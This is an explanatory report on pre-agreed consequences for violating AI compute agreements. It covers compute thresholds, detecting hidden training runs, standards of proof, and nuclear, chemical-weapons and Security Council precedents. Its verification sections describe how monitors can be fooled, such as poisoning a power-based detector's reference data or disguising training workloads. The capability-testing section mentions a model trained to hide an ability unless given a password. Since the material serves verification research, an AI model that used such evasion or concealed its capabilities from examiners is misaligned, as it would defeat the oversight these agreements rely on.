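# Pre-agreed consequences for violations of AI compute agreements

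## What a compute agreement would limit, and what can follow a violation

An AI compute agreement is a proposed kind of treaty in which states would limit, or at least monitor, the computing power used to train AI. As of December 2026, no government is known to have accepted a binding international limit. So far there are proposals, some draft texts by researchers, and early talks between the United States and China. Turning these into a working agreement would raise an old arms control problem, which is how to respond when a party breaks the rules and how much of that response the parties can settle in advance, before anyone knows who the violator will be.

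### Why computing power

Companies train modern AI models by having computers process a huge body of text or other data and gradually adjust each model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For language models, a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate of the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By this rule, its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

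States could check limits on computing power more easily than limits on what a model can do. Techniques for looking inside a model are still too weak to let one party verify another's claims, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the UN but do not speak for it. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that somebody can count, locate and withhold. They sit together in large data centres, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. The computing power behind frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, by the Board's account, so developers cannot easily do without these chips.

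A training-compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which the parties ban a training run or require approval for it. For example, they might ban every run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for every run above 10²². These figures come from a researchers' draft, not from any government. Under these limits, GPT-3 would have needed approval. Outside analysts estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times the level at which runs would be banned. The European Union's AI Act sets a higher threshold with much milder consequences. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk and puts extra duties on its developer.

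A standard chip helps convert FLOP into something an inspector can count. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed equal to one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Training runs fall well short of this rated speed. If they reach 40 per cent of it, a reasonable working assumption, the two thresholds translate into time as follows.

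| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

Anyone who wants to exceed the compute limit quickly therefore needs a thousand chips or more in one place, which a government has some chance of noticing. Someone willing to wait most of a year could do it with a hundred. This is why proposals usually also require parties to declare their facilities. A declared facility is a data centre that a party has opened to monitoring and whose location and chips it has reported to the other parties. A large undeclared cluster is then a violation in itself, whatever its owner was using it for.

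The approach has weaknesses. As the Board notes, a developer can avoid checks that depend on where chips are by renting computing power in another country. Chips that can attest to what they have computed might close that gap, but experts disagree about how hard they would be to develop, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Training methods also improve, so developers get more capability out of the same number of FLOP, and a threshold that made sense when the parties signed may eventually allow what they meant to prohibit.

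### Verification, finding and enforcement

Suppose that power records from a declared facility show 5,000 H100-equivalents running under heavy load for two weeks, enough for about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The operator says the chips were answering customers' queries, not training a model. Verification is the work of establishing whether that is true. A non-compliance finding is a formal decision, by a body or party entitled to make it, that the facts amount to a breach. Enforcement is whatever follows, such as a halt to chip deliveries.

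A state can have excellent evidence that a rival violated an agreement but no agreed way to act on it. People often confuse verification with enforcement, partly because better verification sounds like better enforcement. The Board lists deterrence among the functions of verification, but verification deters violators only if they expect consequences for being caught.

Drafters who want violations to have consequences have to name a trigger, the event that sets a consequence in motion, and decide how much choice remains after it. An automatic consequence takes effect once the trigger occurs, with no further decision, as when a bank's computer adds a late fee after the due date. A pre-authorised consequence lets named parties impose a penalty after the trigger without asking anyone's permission, but does not require them to. For example, a landlord who finds a broken window may keep part of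 the tenant's deposit or let the damage go. A discretionary consequence needs a new collective decision after the violation, as when a club's members must meet and vote before expelling somebody.

If the club's rules require unanimity and the accused member has a vote, the expulsion will fail. Large states often hold a similar position in international bodies, and the main question about pre-agreed penalties is whether any of them can bind a party that can block collective decisions.

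A party with a veto can block discretionary consequences against itself or a friend. Automatic consequences look better, since nobody votes on the penalty, but if the trigger is a finding that the parties must adopt together, that party can still block the finding. Pre-authorised consequences avoid the vote but depend on whether whoever holds the permission is willing to act. There is some precedent for designing around a veto, notably the UN sanctions on Iran that returned in 2025 without a new vote, though Iran itself had no veto.

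### The case for agreeing penalties beforehand, and the case against

Punishing a violation also harms the government that does it. A government that stops selling chips loses the sales, and its companies will complain. It will therefore be tempted to protest the violation but otherwise carry on as before, and a potential violator knows this.

A government should expect to lose by cheating when p × q × L is larger than G, where p is the chance that the others detect the cheating, q is the chance that a penalty follows detection, L is the loss the penalty inflicts, and G is the gain the government expects. If detection is 80 per cent likely but a penalty follows only one time in four, the loss has to exceed five times the gain. If a penalty is certain to follow detection, the loss has to exceed only 1.25 times the gain. Agreeing the penalty beforehand is an attempt to raise q, but it does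 not reduce G, so it may well not be enough when the expected gain is very large. A government that expects the forbidden model to give it lasting superiority over its rivals will not be deterred by tariffs, however certain they are. Against such a government, a consequence would have to stop the training run or prevent the use of the resulting model.

A second advantage of pre-agreed consequences is speed, which matters more here than in most treaties. A violator with 10,000 chips would exceed the example ban's limit in three days. If governments still have to negotiate a response, the model will be finished before they act, and somebody can copy and hide its files. A rule that cuts off chips or access once the trigger occurs could in principle take effect sooner, provided that it doesn't take months to establish that the trigger has occurred.

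Negotiators may also hope that agreeing on penalties in advance will reduce bargaining in a crisis. Without an agreed list, the parties argue about the facts and the punishment at the same time, and a government that dislikes the likely punishment has a reason to doubt the facts. A list doesn't prevent disputes over whether a violation happened, but the parties already know the penalty.

The same features put negotiators off. The most obvious worry is false alarms. As an invented example with an optimistic error rate, suppose that monitors check 200 facilities every month and that one check in a thousand wrongly indicates a violation. That would still produce two or three false alarms a year, and if each triggered an automatic penalty, innocent parties would regularly be punished. Someone can review the alarms first, but each layer of review slows the response and may give the accused a chance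 to obstruct it.

Governments also dislike losing their discretion. A rule simple enough to operate automatically may treat a training run that exceeds the threshold through an accounting error the same as a secret military project. Leaders may want to overlook a small breach to save a larger negotiation. A penalty can also provoke retaliation or drive the target out of the agreement, so that the other parties lose their inspectors when they most want them. An automatic rule leaves governments no chance to weigh that risk first.

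These objections apply most strongly to penalties that are both severe and automatic. They apply less to small penalties that the parties can reverse, such as a short suspension of chip deliveries while inspectors check again. Also, the more a government fears an automatic penalty, the harder it will push for a trigger so narrow that almost nothing sets it off.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

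Governments have not begun negotiating any of this. On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, but used the term "AI" instead of "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for it. In both versions, which appear in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

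Even the channel has gaps. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, pointed out that the two sides share no definition of an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Agreeing on when to impose a penalty will be much harder. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

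In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by Russian state media. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also noted. The understanding covers only the use of AI, not training. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails",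 according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He didn't say what the guardrails would be or when talks on them would start. Neither government seems to have reported a separate November session of the Dialogue.

A different group of states asked for more on 21 September, when 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Some press accounts described a body that would itself verify compliance, which is stronger than what the leaders signed. They proposed no limit on computing power and no penalties. The call creates no agency and leaves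 the thresholds to later negotiation, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The original signatories include none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, any of which could veto enforcement through the council.

VOA quoted Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. How that fits with joint guardrails is unclear, and he may not regard a bilateral deal with Xi as globalist.

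China's position is less clear. When a reporter asked in September about American calls to slow frontier development, a Foreign Ministry spokesman answered that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the spokesman was responding to how the calls were framed and took no position on any particular mechanism. He pointed out that the best-known call, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, came with proposals to block chip sales to China and preserve the American lead. He thinks Beijing will weigh the competitive effect of such a plan along with its safety benefits.

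The Chinese government is much more direct about chip controls. The US Commerce Department tightened them again on 16 November, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The next day a Foreign Ministry spokesman described US controls as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*, a report in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. A halt to chip sales is among the most obvious penalties for breaking a compute agreement, but the United States already applies much of that penalty to China without an agreement. Nvidia has stopped shipping even its licensed H200 chips there. American negotiators who wanted to threaten a cut-off would probably have to restore some sales first.

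Trump and Xi plan to meet again on 14 and 15 December, around the G20 summit near Miami. AI regulation is on the agenda, along with trade and Taiwan, according to a South China Morning Post report that the German investor site aktiencheck.de summarised in *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

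## From evidence to a finding of violation

If these talks produce a compute agreement, someone will have to decide that a party has violated it before a penalty can follow. The evidence will often be indirect, the accused government will probably deny the violation, and the chips may keep running during the dispute. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have dealt with similar disputes for decades, and some took weeks to reach a formal finding while others took years.

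### Five steps, and where the time goes

In the earlier example, a declared facility's power records show 5,000 H100-equivalents under heavy load for two weeks. No treaty specifies what should happen next, but a procedure modelled on existing inspectorates would probably work as follows.

| Step | Who acts | What the accused may answer | Where delay enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Software flags a pattern and an analyst at the inspectorate looks at it | Nothing yet | Hardly at all: seconds to a day |
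| Clarification request | The inspectorate writes to the government, which asks the operator | The sensor is faulty, or the work was lawful and here are the logs | Partial answers that need another letter |
| Inspection | Inspectors count chips and re-run a sample of the logged work | Some rooms and files are military or commercial secrets | Haggling over access, while staff can delete files |
| Technical report | The inspectorate's experts set out the facts and how sure they are | Comments on the draft, or a rival analysis | Re-running work, rounds of comment |
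| Formal finding | A council of member governments votes | A defence, or an offer to put things right | Meeting calendars, lobbying, hopes of a negotiated way out |

If everyone hurries, the alert might take a day, the reply a week, the inspection four days, and the report and the vote two weeks each. In those 40 days, a violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform nearly 14 times the example ban's FLOP threshold, so only a pause at a step before the vote could stop the run.

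Some of the delay is deliberate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that the inspecting side wants activities checked soon after they happen, whereas the inspected side may prefer a longer gap because old records reveal fewer secrets. Re-running logged work also requires a computing facility that both sides trust not to leak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "a tall order", and no such facility is known to exist between the United States and China.

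### What the inspectors would have to show

Late and wrong declarations are the easiest breaches to establish. A government misses a deadline, or it declares 4,000 chips where inspectors count 5,000. Inspectors can also use records that the declaring government didn't write. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues that contains the example limits, relies on several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, with international spot checks on a sample. Many wrong declarations will be clerical errors, and it is much harder to show that a wrong number was deliberate than to show that it is wrong.

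Refused access is nearly as simple. Inspectors arrive with a valid request, guards turn them away, and both sides know the date and hour. The government may have an honest reason. As Harack and colleagues note, armed forces that depend on AI chips won't want a rival to know where all the chips are. The government may also claim that the request exceeded the inspectors' rights. Both arguments are about whether the refusal was justified, and nobody has to work out what the chips were doing to settle them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to treat a party that won't cooperate. The other parties can presume that it is hiding a real violation, or the treaty can define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The second seems fairer to a government with genuine secrets, and it is enough to support a modest penalty.

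Disabled monitoring falls somewhere in between. A dead sensor is noticed at once, but a power cut, a failed part and a severed cable may look the same from a distance. Seals and cameras help narrow down the cause. A monitor that appears to work but misses violations is worse, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows how an operator might produce one. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. Some of those recordings were used to set the alarm level. Adding 18 five-second samples of training, 90 seconds in all, to the 340 permitted ones was enough to reduce detection of one disguised run to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still caught undisguised training, so testing it with a known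 training job didn't reveal the fault. To prove this violation, inspectors would have to establish what the operator ran while they were making their recordings.

Inspectors have to find an undeclared cluster before they can prove anything about it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. One of that size draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place beside a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 the installation fits in a 12-metre container. If a government actively hides its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres,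 according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a later edition of Scher and Thiergart's report.

They acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller clusters. But a cluster of a thousand H100-equivalents, well below the visible size, could break the example ban in about a month. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings, but this would miss chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. Once inspectors locate an undeclared cluster, its absence from the declared list is enough to find a violation, whatever the chips were computing.

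### Why a banned run is harder to prove

Methods for detecting training have improved quickly, at least in laboratories. In a day-long test, Kimpson's detector caught all 188 stretches of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used one chip running a small model, and the operator didn't adapt to the detector. If the same false-alarm rate held for 1,000 chips, each with its own probe, the inspectorate would get about 2,700 false alarms a day.

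Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested metering the whole facility's power instead. In a large training run the chips alternate, about once a second, between heavy calculation and a lull while they exchange results. This gives the power draw a rhythm, which their software follows even as the rhythm drifts. On simulated data it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise they found, varying the amount of work between exchanges, hid the training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows. A full day of monitoring still detected 87 per cent of the disguised runs, and in a small experiment the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result. The method's weakness as legal evidence is that lawful work, such as processing queries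 in bulk, can produce a similar rhythm.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that identifies training runs from counters built into Nvidia chips, which record measures such as power, temperature and memory use. Across nine chip models, it recognised 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. When training was disguised in the ways that were hardest to detect, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. The method also assumes that the operator can't falsify the counters, but a state with full control of its chips might be able to do so unless the hardware prevents it.

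Even perfect detection of training wouldn't prove a violation, because small training runs are lawful. Inspectors have to show that the work belonged to one run, perhaps spread across several sites, and that the run's total compute exceeded the limit. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to cheat might split a run across many small clusters of, say, 5,000 chips. Refusing inspectors entry is easier to prove because it is a single event with witnesses.

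An honest operator accused of a violation also has difficulty clearing itself, because it has to show that no banned run took place. Harack and colleagues point out that it is usually much easier to show that something exists than that it doesn't. The operator's best defence is to show that it had too little compute left for such a run. If inspectors confirm that 70 per cent of the 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the facility with 5,000 H100-equivalents was used to answer customers' queries, the remaining 7 × 10²³ FLOP is too little for a banned run, unless other sites contributed to it.

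### Could a capability test be the trigger?

If the training run is hard to see, inspectors might examine the model instead. An agreement could name a score on dangerous tasks as its trigger, but the score depends on how the examiners run the test. With one attempt per task, a model with a 30 per cent chance of success at each attempt would score about 30 per cent and stay under a treaty limit of 50 per cent. If the examiners allow five independent attempts and count any success, its expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Better instructions, outside tools or extra training can also change the score. The parties could fix all these conditions in advance, but then a violator would know exactly what to prepare for.

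Harack and colleagues treat capability test results as lower bounds because users keep discovering new abilities for months after a model's release. A government could also train a model to hide an ability unless the user enters a password, and it is unclear whether skilled examiners with full access would notice. Scher and Thiergart raise the more basic difficulty of confirming that the tested model is the one the party actually uses. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone if built under current conditions. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their report adds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

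A high score deserves far more weight than a low one, because a model that repeatedly performs a forbidden task in front of witnesses has the ability, while a failure proves little. Where the treaty limits training compute, even a high score doesn't prove a breach, since better algorithms might have produced the same ability with fewer FLOP. A high score could reasonably prompt a clarification request or an inspection, but it would be a poor trigger for a penalty unless the treaty banned the capability itself. A low score shouldn't end an inquiry that began for other reasons. If a party refuses a reasonable test, Harack and colleagues think the other governments might treat it as non-compliant.

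### Why one alert proves little

An inspectorate that checks 500 sites every month makes 6,000 checks a year. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would get about 60 false alarms a year even if nobody cheated, far too many for every alarm to trigger a penalty automatically.

A low false-alarm rate can also mislead people, because most alerts may still be false if few parties cheat. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 parties cheat, and that a test catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest parties. The test flags 18 cheats and 49 of the 980 honest parties, so only 27 per cent of the 67 flagged parties are cheating.

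A second test of the same quality, applied to the 67 parties, flags on average 16.2 of the 18 cheats and 2.45 of the 49 honest parties. The chance that a party with two alerts is cheating is therefore 16.2 ÷ 18.65, or 87 per cent. The calculation is quicker with odds. Each alert multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, so they rise from 2:98 to 36:98 after the first alert and 648:98 after the second.

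This only works if the two tests make their mistakes independently. If whatever caused the first false alert has an even chance of causing a second, 24.5 of the 49 honest parties get another alert, and the chance of cheating after two alerts is only 40 per cent. If the second test always repeats the first one's result, the chance stays at 27 per cent. An honest site that processes queries in bulk might well set off both a probe on the chip and a meter on the building. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including taps on the network between chips, interviews with staff and whistleblower programmes. An engineer's testimony would add more to a suspicious power reading than a second power reading would.

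Monitoring a site for longer reduces the effect of random errors. For each five-minute window, Kimpson and colleagues compute p, the chance that an honest site would look at least as much like training as the monitored site does. They convert p into a score of 1 ÷ (2√p), which averages one for an honest site, and multiply the scores over the day. An alarm is raised when the product exceeds 1,000, which should happen to no more than about one honest site in a thousand, however long the monitoring lasts. It happened in three of 2,000 simulated honest days. But the guarantee holds only if real honest sites resemble the simulated ones. If a site's lawful work consistently looks too much like training, every new window raises the product, and longer monitoring makes a false alarm more likely.

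The 2 per cent rate of cheating is an assumption, and governments may disagree about it. A government that assumes 20 per cent will conclude from the same single alert that there is an 82 per cent chance the accused is guilty, while one that assumes half a per cent will put the chance at 8 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, and no improvement in the software's reporting will make them agree. They would need either much stronger evidence or a rule, agreed beforehand, on how much evidence is enough.

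### How much proof for which consequence

The proof required for a penalty should depend on the harm a mistake would do. Let P be the probability that the party cheated, B the benefit of penalising a real cheat, and H the harm of penalising an innocent party. A penalty is worth imposing when P × B is greater than (1 − P) × H, or equivalently, when P is greater than H ÷ (H + B). If an embargo does four times as much harm when wrong as good when right, P has to exceed 80 per cent. If a two-day pause does four times as much good when right as harm when wrong, P only has to exceed 20 per cent. In the example above, a single alert puts the probability of cheating at 27 per cent, which would justify the pause but not the embargo.

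Governments won't agree on the values of B and H, so a treaty would more likely express its standards of proof in words, such as "reasonable grounds to believe" for one step and "clear and convincing evidence" for a more serious one. The alarm level can vary too. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for secret training may want a sensitive setting and accept more false alarms, which makes sense if an alert leads only to a question. Harack and colleagues regard how much certainty to require as a political choice and observe that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable.

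### How the nuclear inspectorate makes findings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under Article XII.C of its Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board can find non-compliance by a simple majority of those voting. It then calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The standard safeguards agreement also lets the Board make that report when the Agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". This is much easier to establish than diversion, and keeping inspectors out may be enough to meet the condition.

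| State | Earlier event | Finding | Time between | Vote (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Request to inspect two undeclared sites, 9 February 1993 | 1 April 1993 | 51 days | 28–2–4 |
| Iran | Report listing past breaches, 10 November 2003 | 24 September 2005 | 22 months | 22–1–12 |
| Iran | Report of uranium particles at an undeclared site, November 2019 | 12 June 2025 | 5 years 7 months | 19–3–11 |

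North Korea's case moved fastest. It had declared a single small separation of plutonium, but the Agency's samples suggested several over a number of years. The Director General, Hans Blix, asked to inspect two sites thought to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, said the sites were military, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found a violation based on the inconsistency in the accounts and the refusal, without having established how much plutonium North Korea possessed.

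The Board had better evidence on Iran in 2003 but took longer to find a violation. An Iranian opposition group had revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and the Director General's report of November 2003 described undeclared work going back many years. The Board held off while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Tehran, which agreed to suspend enrichment. It made its finding only after Iran restarted uranium conversion in August 2005, and it waited until February 2006 to vote to report the case to the Security Council. The main facts had been known for nearly two years when the Board made its finding, so the diplomacy had changed more than the evidence.

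The 2025 finding again relied heavily on a failure to cooperate. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran never declared, and the Agency judged that Iran had not credibly explained them. The Board cited Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the finding. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote.

The Board was more lenient with South Korea in 2004, when the country admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance, citing the small quantities and South Korea's cooperation. The decision is defensible, but it shows that a proven breach doesn't automatically lead to a finding. A state with fewer friends on the Board might have fared worse.

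### Establishing the act and naming the culprit

In Syria, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) first had to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons. Its Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014, could answer that question but had no mandate to say who was responsible. A joint body with the UN took on that task from 2015, until a Russian veto in the Security Council ended its work in 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify those responsible, over Russian and Syrian opposition. The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in 2019.

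After the attack on Douma in April 2018, investigators took much longer to name the perpetrator than to find that a chemical weapon had been used. The Fact-Finding Mission reported in March 2019, nearly 11 months after the attack, that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon. The Investigation and Identification Team named the Syrian air force in January 2023, almost four years later. It applied the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court would require, and it had no access to the site because Syria refused to cooperate.

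A compute agreement could have the same gap. Inspectors might obtain the files of a model that somebody must have trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They would then have good evidence of a banned run but might not know who ordered it. The developer may have rented chips in another country, or a company may have deceived its own government. Drafters could avoid much of this problem by making each state answerable for every large run on its territory, whoever ordered it. Inspectors would then need to prove only where the run took place. But some governments would face consequences for violations they had tried to prevent.

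### Experts or governments

Findings by experts are usually more consistent than votes by governments, and a government can't bargain them away for a concession on trade or Taiwan. But expert bodies depend on member states for funding and access, and few states will let a few engineers trigger an embargo on a major power. A vote by governments carries more authority and lets them consider whether a finding would do more harm than good. It also gives the accused state time to lobby, as Iran was able to do for nearly two years from 2003.

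Whether experts or governments should decide that a violation has occurred probably depends on the breach. Experts could find, without any vote, that a declaration is late, that inspectors didn't get in by the deadline, or that a monitor has stopped reporting and nobody has restored it. These findings require little judgement, and the penalties for them could be small and easy to reverse. Deciding whether a banned training run took place means judging uncertain evidence, and the penalty would presumably be severe, so governments will insist on making that decision themselves. They could still require the experts to publish their report by a fixed date, stating how confident they are, so that any government that chose to ignore it would have to do so publicly.

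## Vetoes and voting rules

If governments keep the decision on serious violations, a lot depends on how many of them have to agree. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five security agreements for lessons about AI and noted that the IAEA cannot punish anyone itself. That power lies with the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any penalty.

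### How the veto works

The Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article 27 of the UN Charter (United Nations, *Chapter V*) requires nine votes for any decision that isn't procedural, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". One permanent member can defeat a draft that the other 14 support. By long practice, an abstention doesn't count as a veto. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members, so a permanent member usually can't stop the Council from discussing a violation, but it can veto any punishment.

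The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. Sanctions and military action come under Chapter VII, where an accused permanent member may vote. Even the narrow abstention rule has largely fallen out of use. Australia and Ukraine called for its revival in October 2014, seven months after Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the referendum it was backing in Crimea.

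If the UN Security Council promises in one resolution to punish the next violation, it still has to pass another resolution when the violation happens, and any permanent member can veto that one. The Charter sets no penalty for members who vote against a measure they once promised. The Council could avoid the second vote by making the penalty automatic, with wording in the first resolution such as "from the day the inspectors report a violation, all states shall stop selling the following goods". Members who want to protect the accused or keep their options open tend to offer a promise instead.

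### Iraq and "automaticity"

By November 2002, Iraq had been without UN inspectors for almost four years. All 15 members of the UN Security Council agreed in *Resolution 1441* (2002) that Iraq was already in "material breach" of its duty to disarm, and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to declare its weapons programmes in full. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach. The inspectors had to report any failure to comply immediately, and the Council would then meet to "consider the situation". The Council also recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences".

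So the resolution contained a finding, a trigger and a duty to meet, but did not specify what the meeting had to decide. Diplomats argued over "automaticity", the idea that a further breach would by itself authorise war. At the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002), the American ambassador, John Negroponte, said the resolution contained no automaticity and no "hidden triggers", but would not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions if the Council failed to act decisively. The British ambassador also denied automaticity and promised that a further breach would return to the Council "for discussion". Mexico's ambassador went further and said force would require the Council's explicit agreement. France welcomed a two-stage process under the Council's control. China expected the Council to consider the inspectors' report and "take a position", according to *Development of UK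 strategy and options, September to November 2002*, a chapter of the British Iraq Inquiry's report.

Everyone could vote for the text because it required a discussion and left open whether a decision had to follow. In early 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. President Jacques Chirac said on 10 March that France would vote against it whatever the circumstances. The sponsors also lacked the nine votes needed to pass it. They withdrew the draft on 17 March, and American-led forces invaded three days later. The United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breach had revived a 1990 authorisation to use force. Many international lawyers rejected this argument, and Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, later called the invasion illegal.

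The threat of a veto helped stop the Council from approving the Iraq war, but it didn't prevent the war. Investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq, so the governments that wanted more time for inspections had a good case. If an incomplete declaration had automatically authorised force, the Council might well have approved a war over weapons that didn't exist.

### Syria: measures without a list

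In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. According to *Syria* (2017), a briefing by the independent organisation Security Council Report, the two governments drafted the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2118* (2013), which endorsed the plan. In paragraph 21, the Council decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII" if anyone broke the resolution's terms.

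This is firmer than the warning to Iraq, but it doesn't specify the measures, a deadline or who decides whether a violation has occurred. By 2017, a joint team from the UN and the OPCW had attributed three chemical attacks to the Syrian government and one to Islamic State. Britain, France and the United States proposed a resolution to freeze the assets of 21 Syrian individuals, companies and organisations, ban travel by the individuals and restrict supplies of materials such as chlorine. On 28 February 2017, nine members voted for the draft, three voted against and three abstained. The draft failed because Russia and China, which have vetoes, voted against it.

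The United Nations' *Double Veto Prevents Security Council from Adopting Draft Resolution* reports that France and Japan reminded the other members of the promise made in 2013, and that Sweden said the Council had failed to keep it. Russia called the evidence uncorroborated, and China thought it was too early to reach a conclusion. Neither disputes the promise in the UN's summary of the speeches. They could accept it and still veto the sanctions because nobody had agreed how much proof would be enough.

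Some of the objections deserved an answer. Egypt and Ethiopia both abstained. Egypt complained that the investigators had not accused the people on the sanctions list, and Ethiopia noted that the investigators claimed only "sufficient information", a lower standard than sufficient evidence. A better clause would have settled in 2013, when the members still agreed, what standard of proof applied and how to choose targets, though the negotiators might have rejected it.

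### North Korea: a trigger and a penalty, but no number

The UN Security Council came closest to an automatic consequence in December 2017, weeks after North Korea tested an intercontinental missile. In paragraph 28 of *Resolution 2397*, it decided that after another nuclear test or intercontinental launch, the Council "will take action to restrict further the export to the DPRK of petroleum". The clause specifies the trigger and the type of penalty, but not the size of the cut.

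In May 2022 the United States proposed tighter UN sanctions after counting six North Korean intercontinental ballistic missile launches since January. According to Security Council Report (2022), its draft resolution would have lowered the cap on oil exports to North Korea by 25 per cent, from 4 million to 3 million barrels a year for crude, and banned tobacco exports to the country. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed it.

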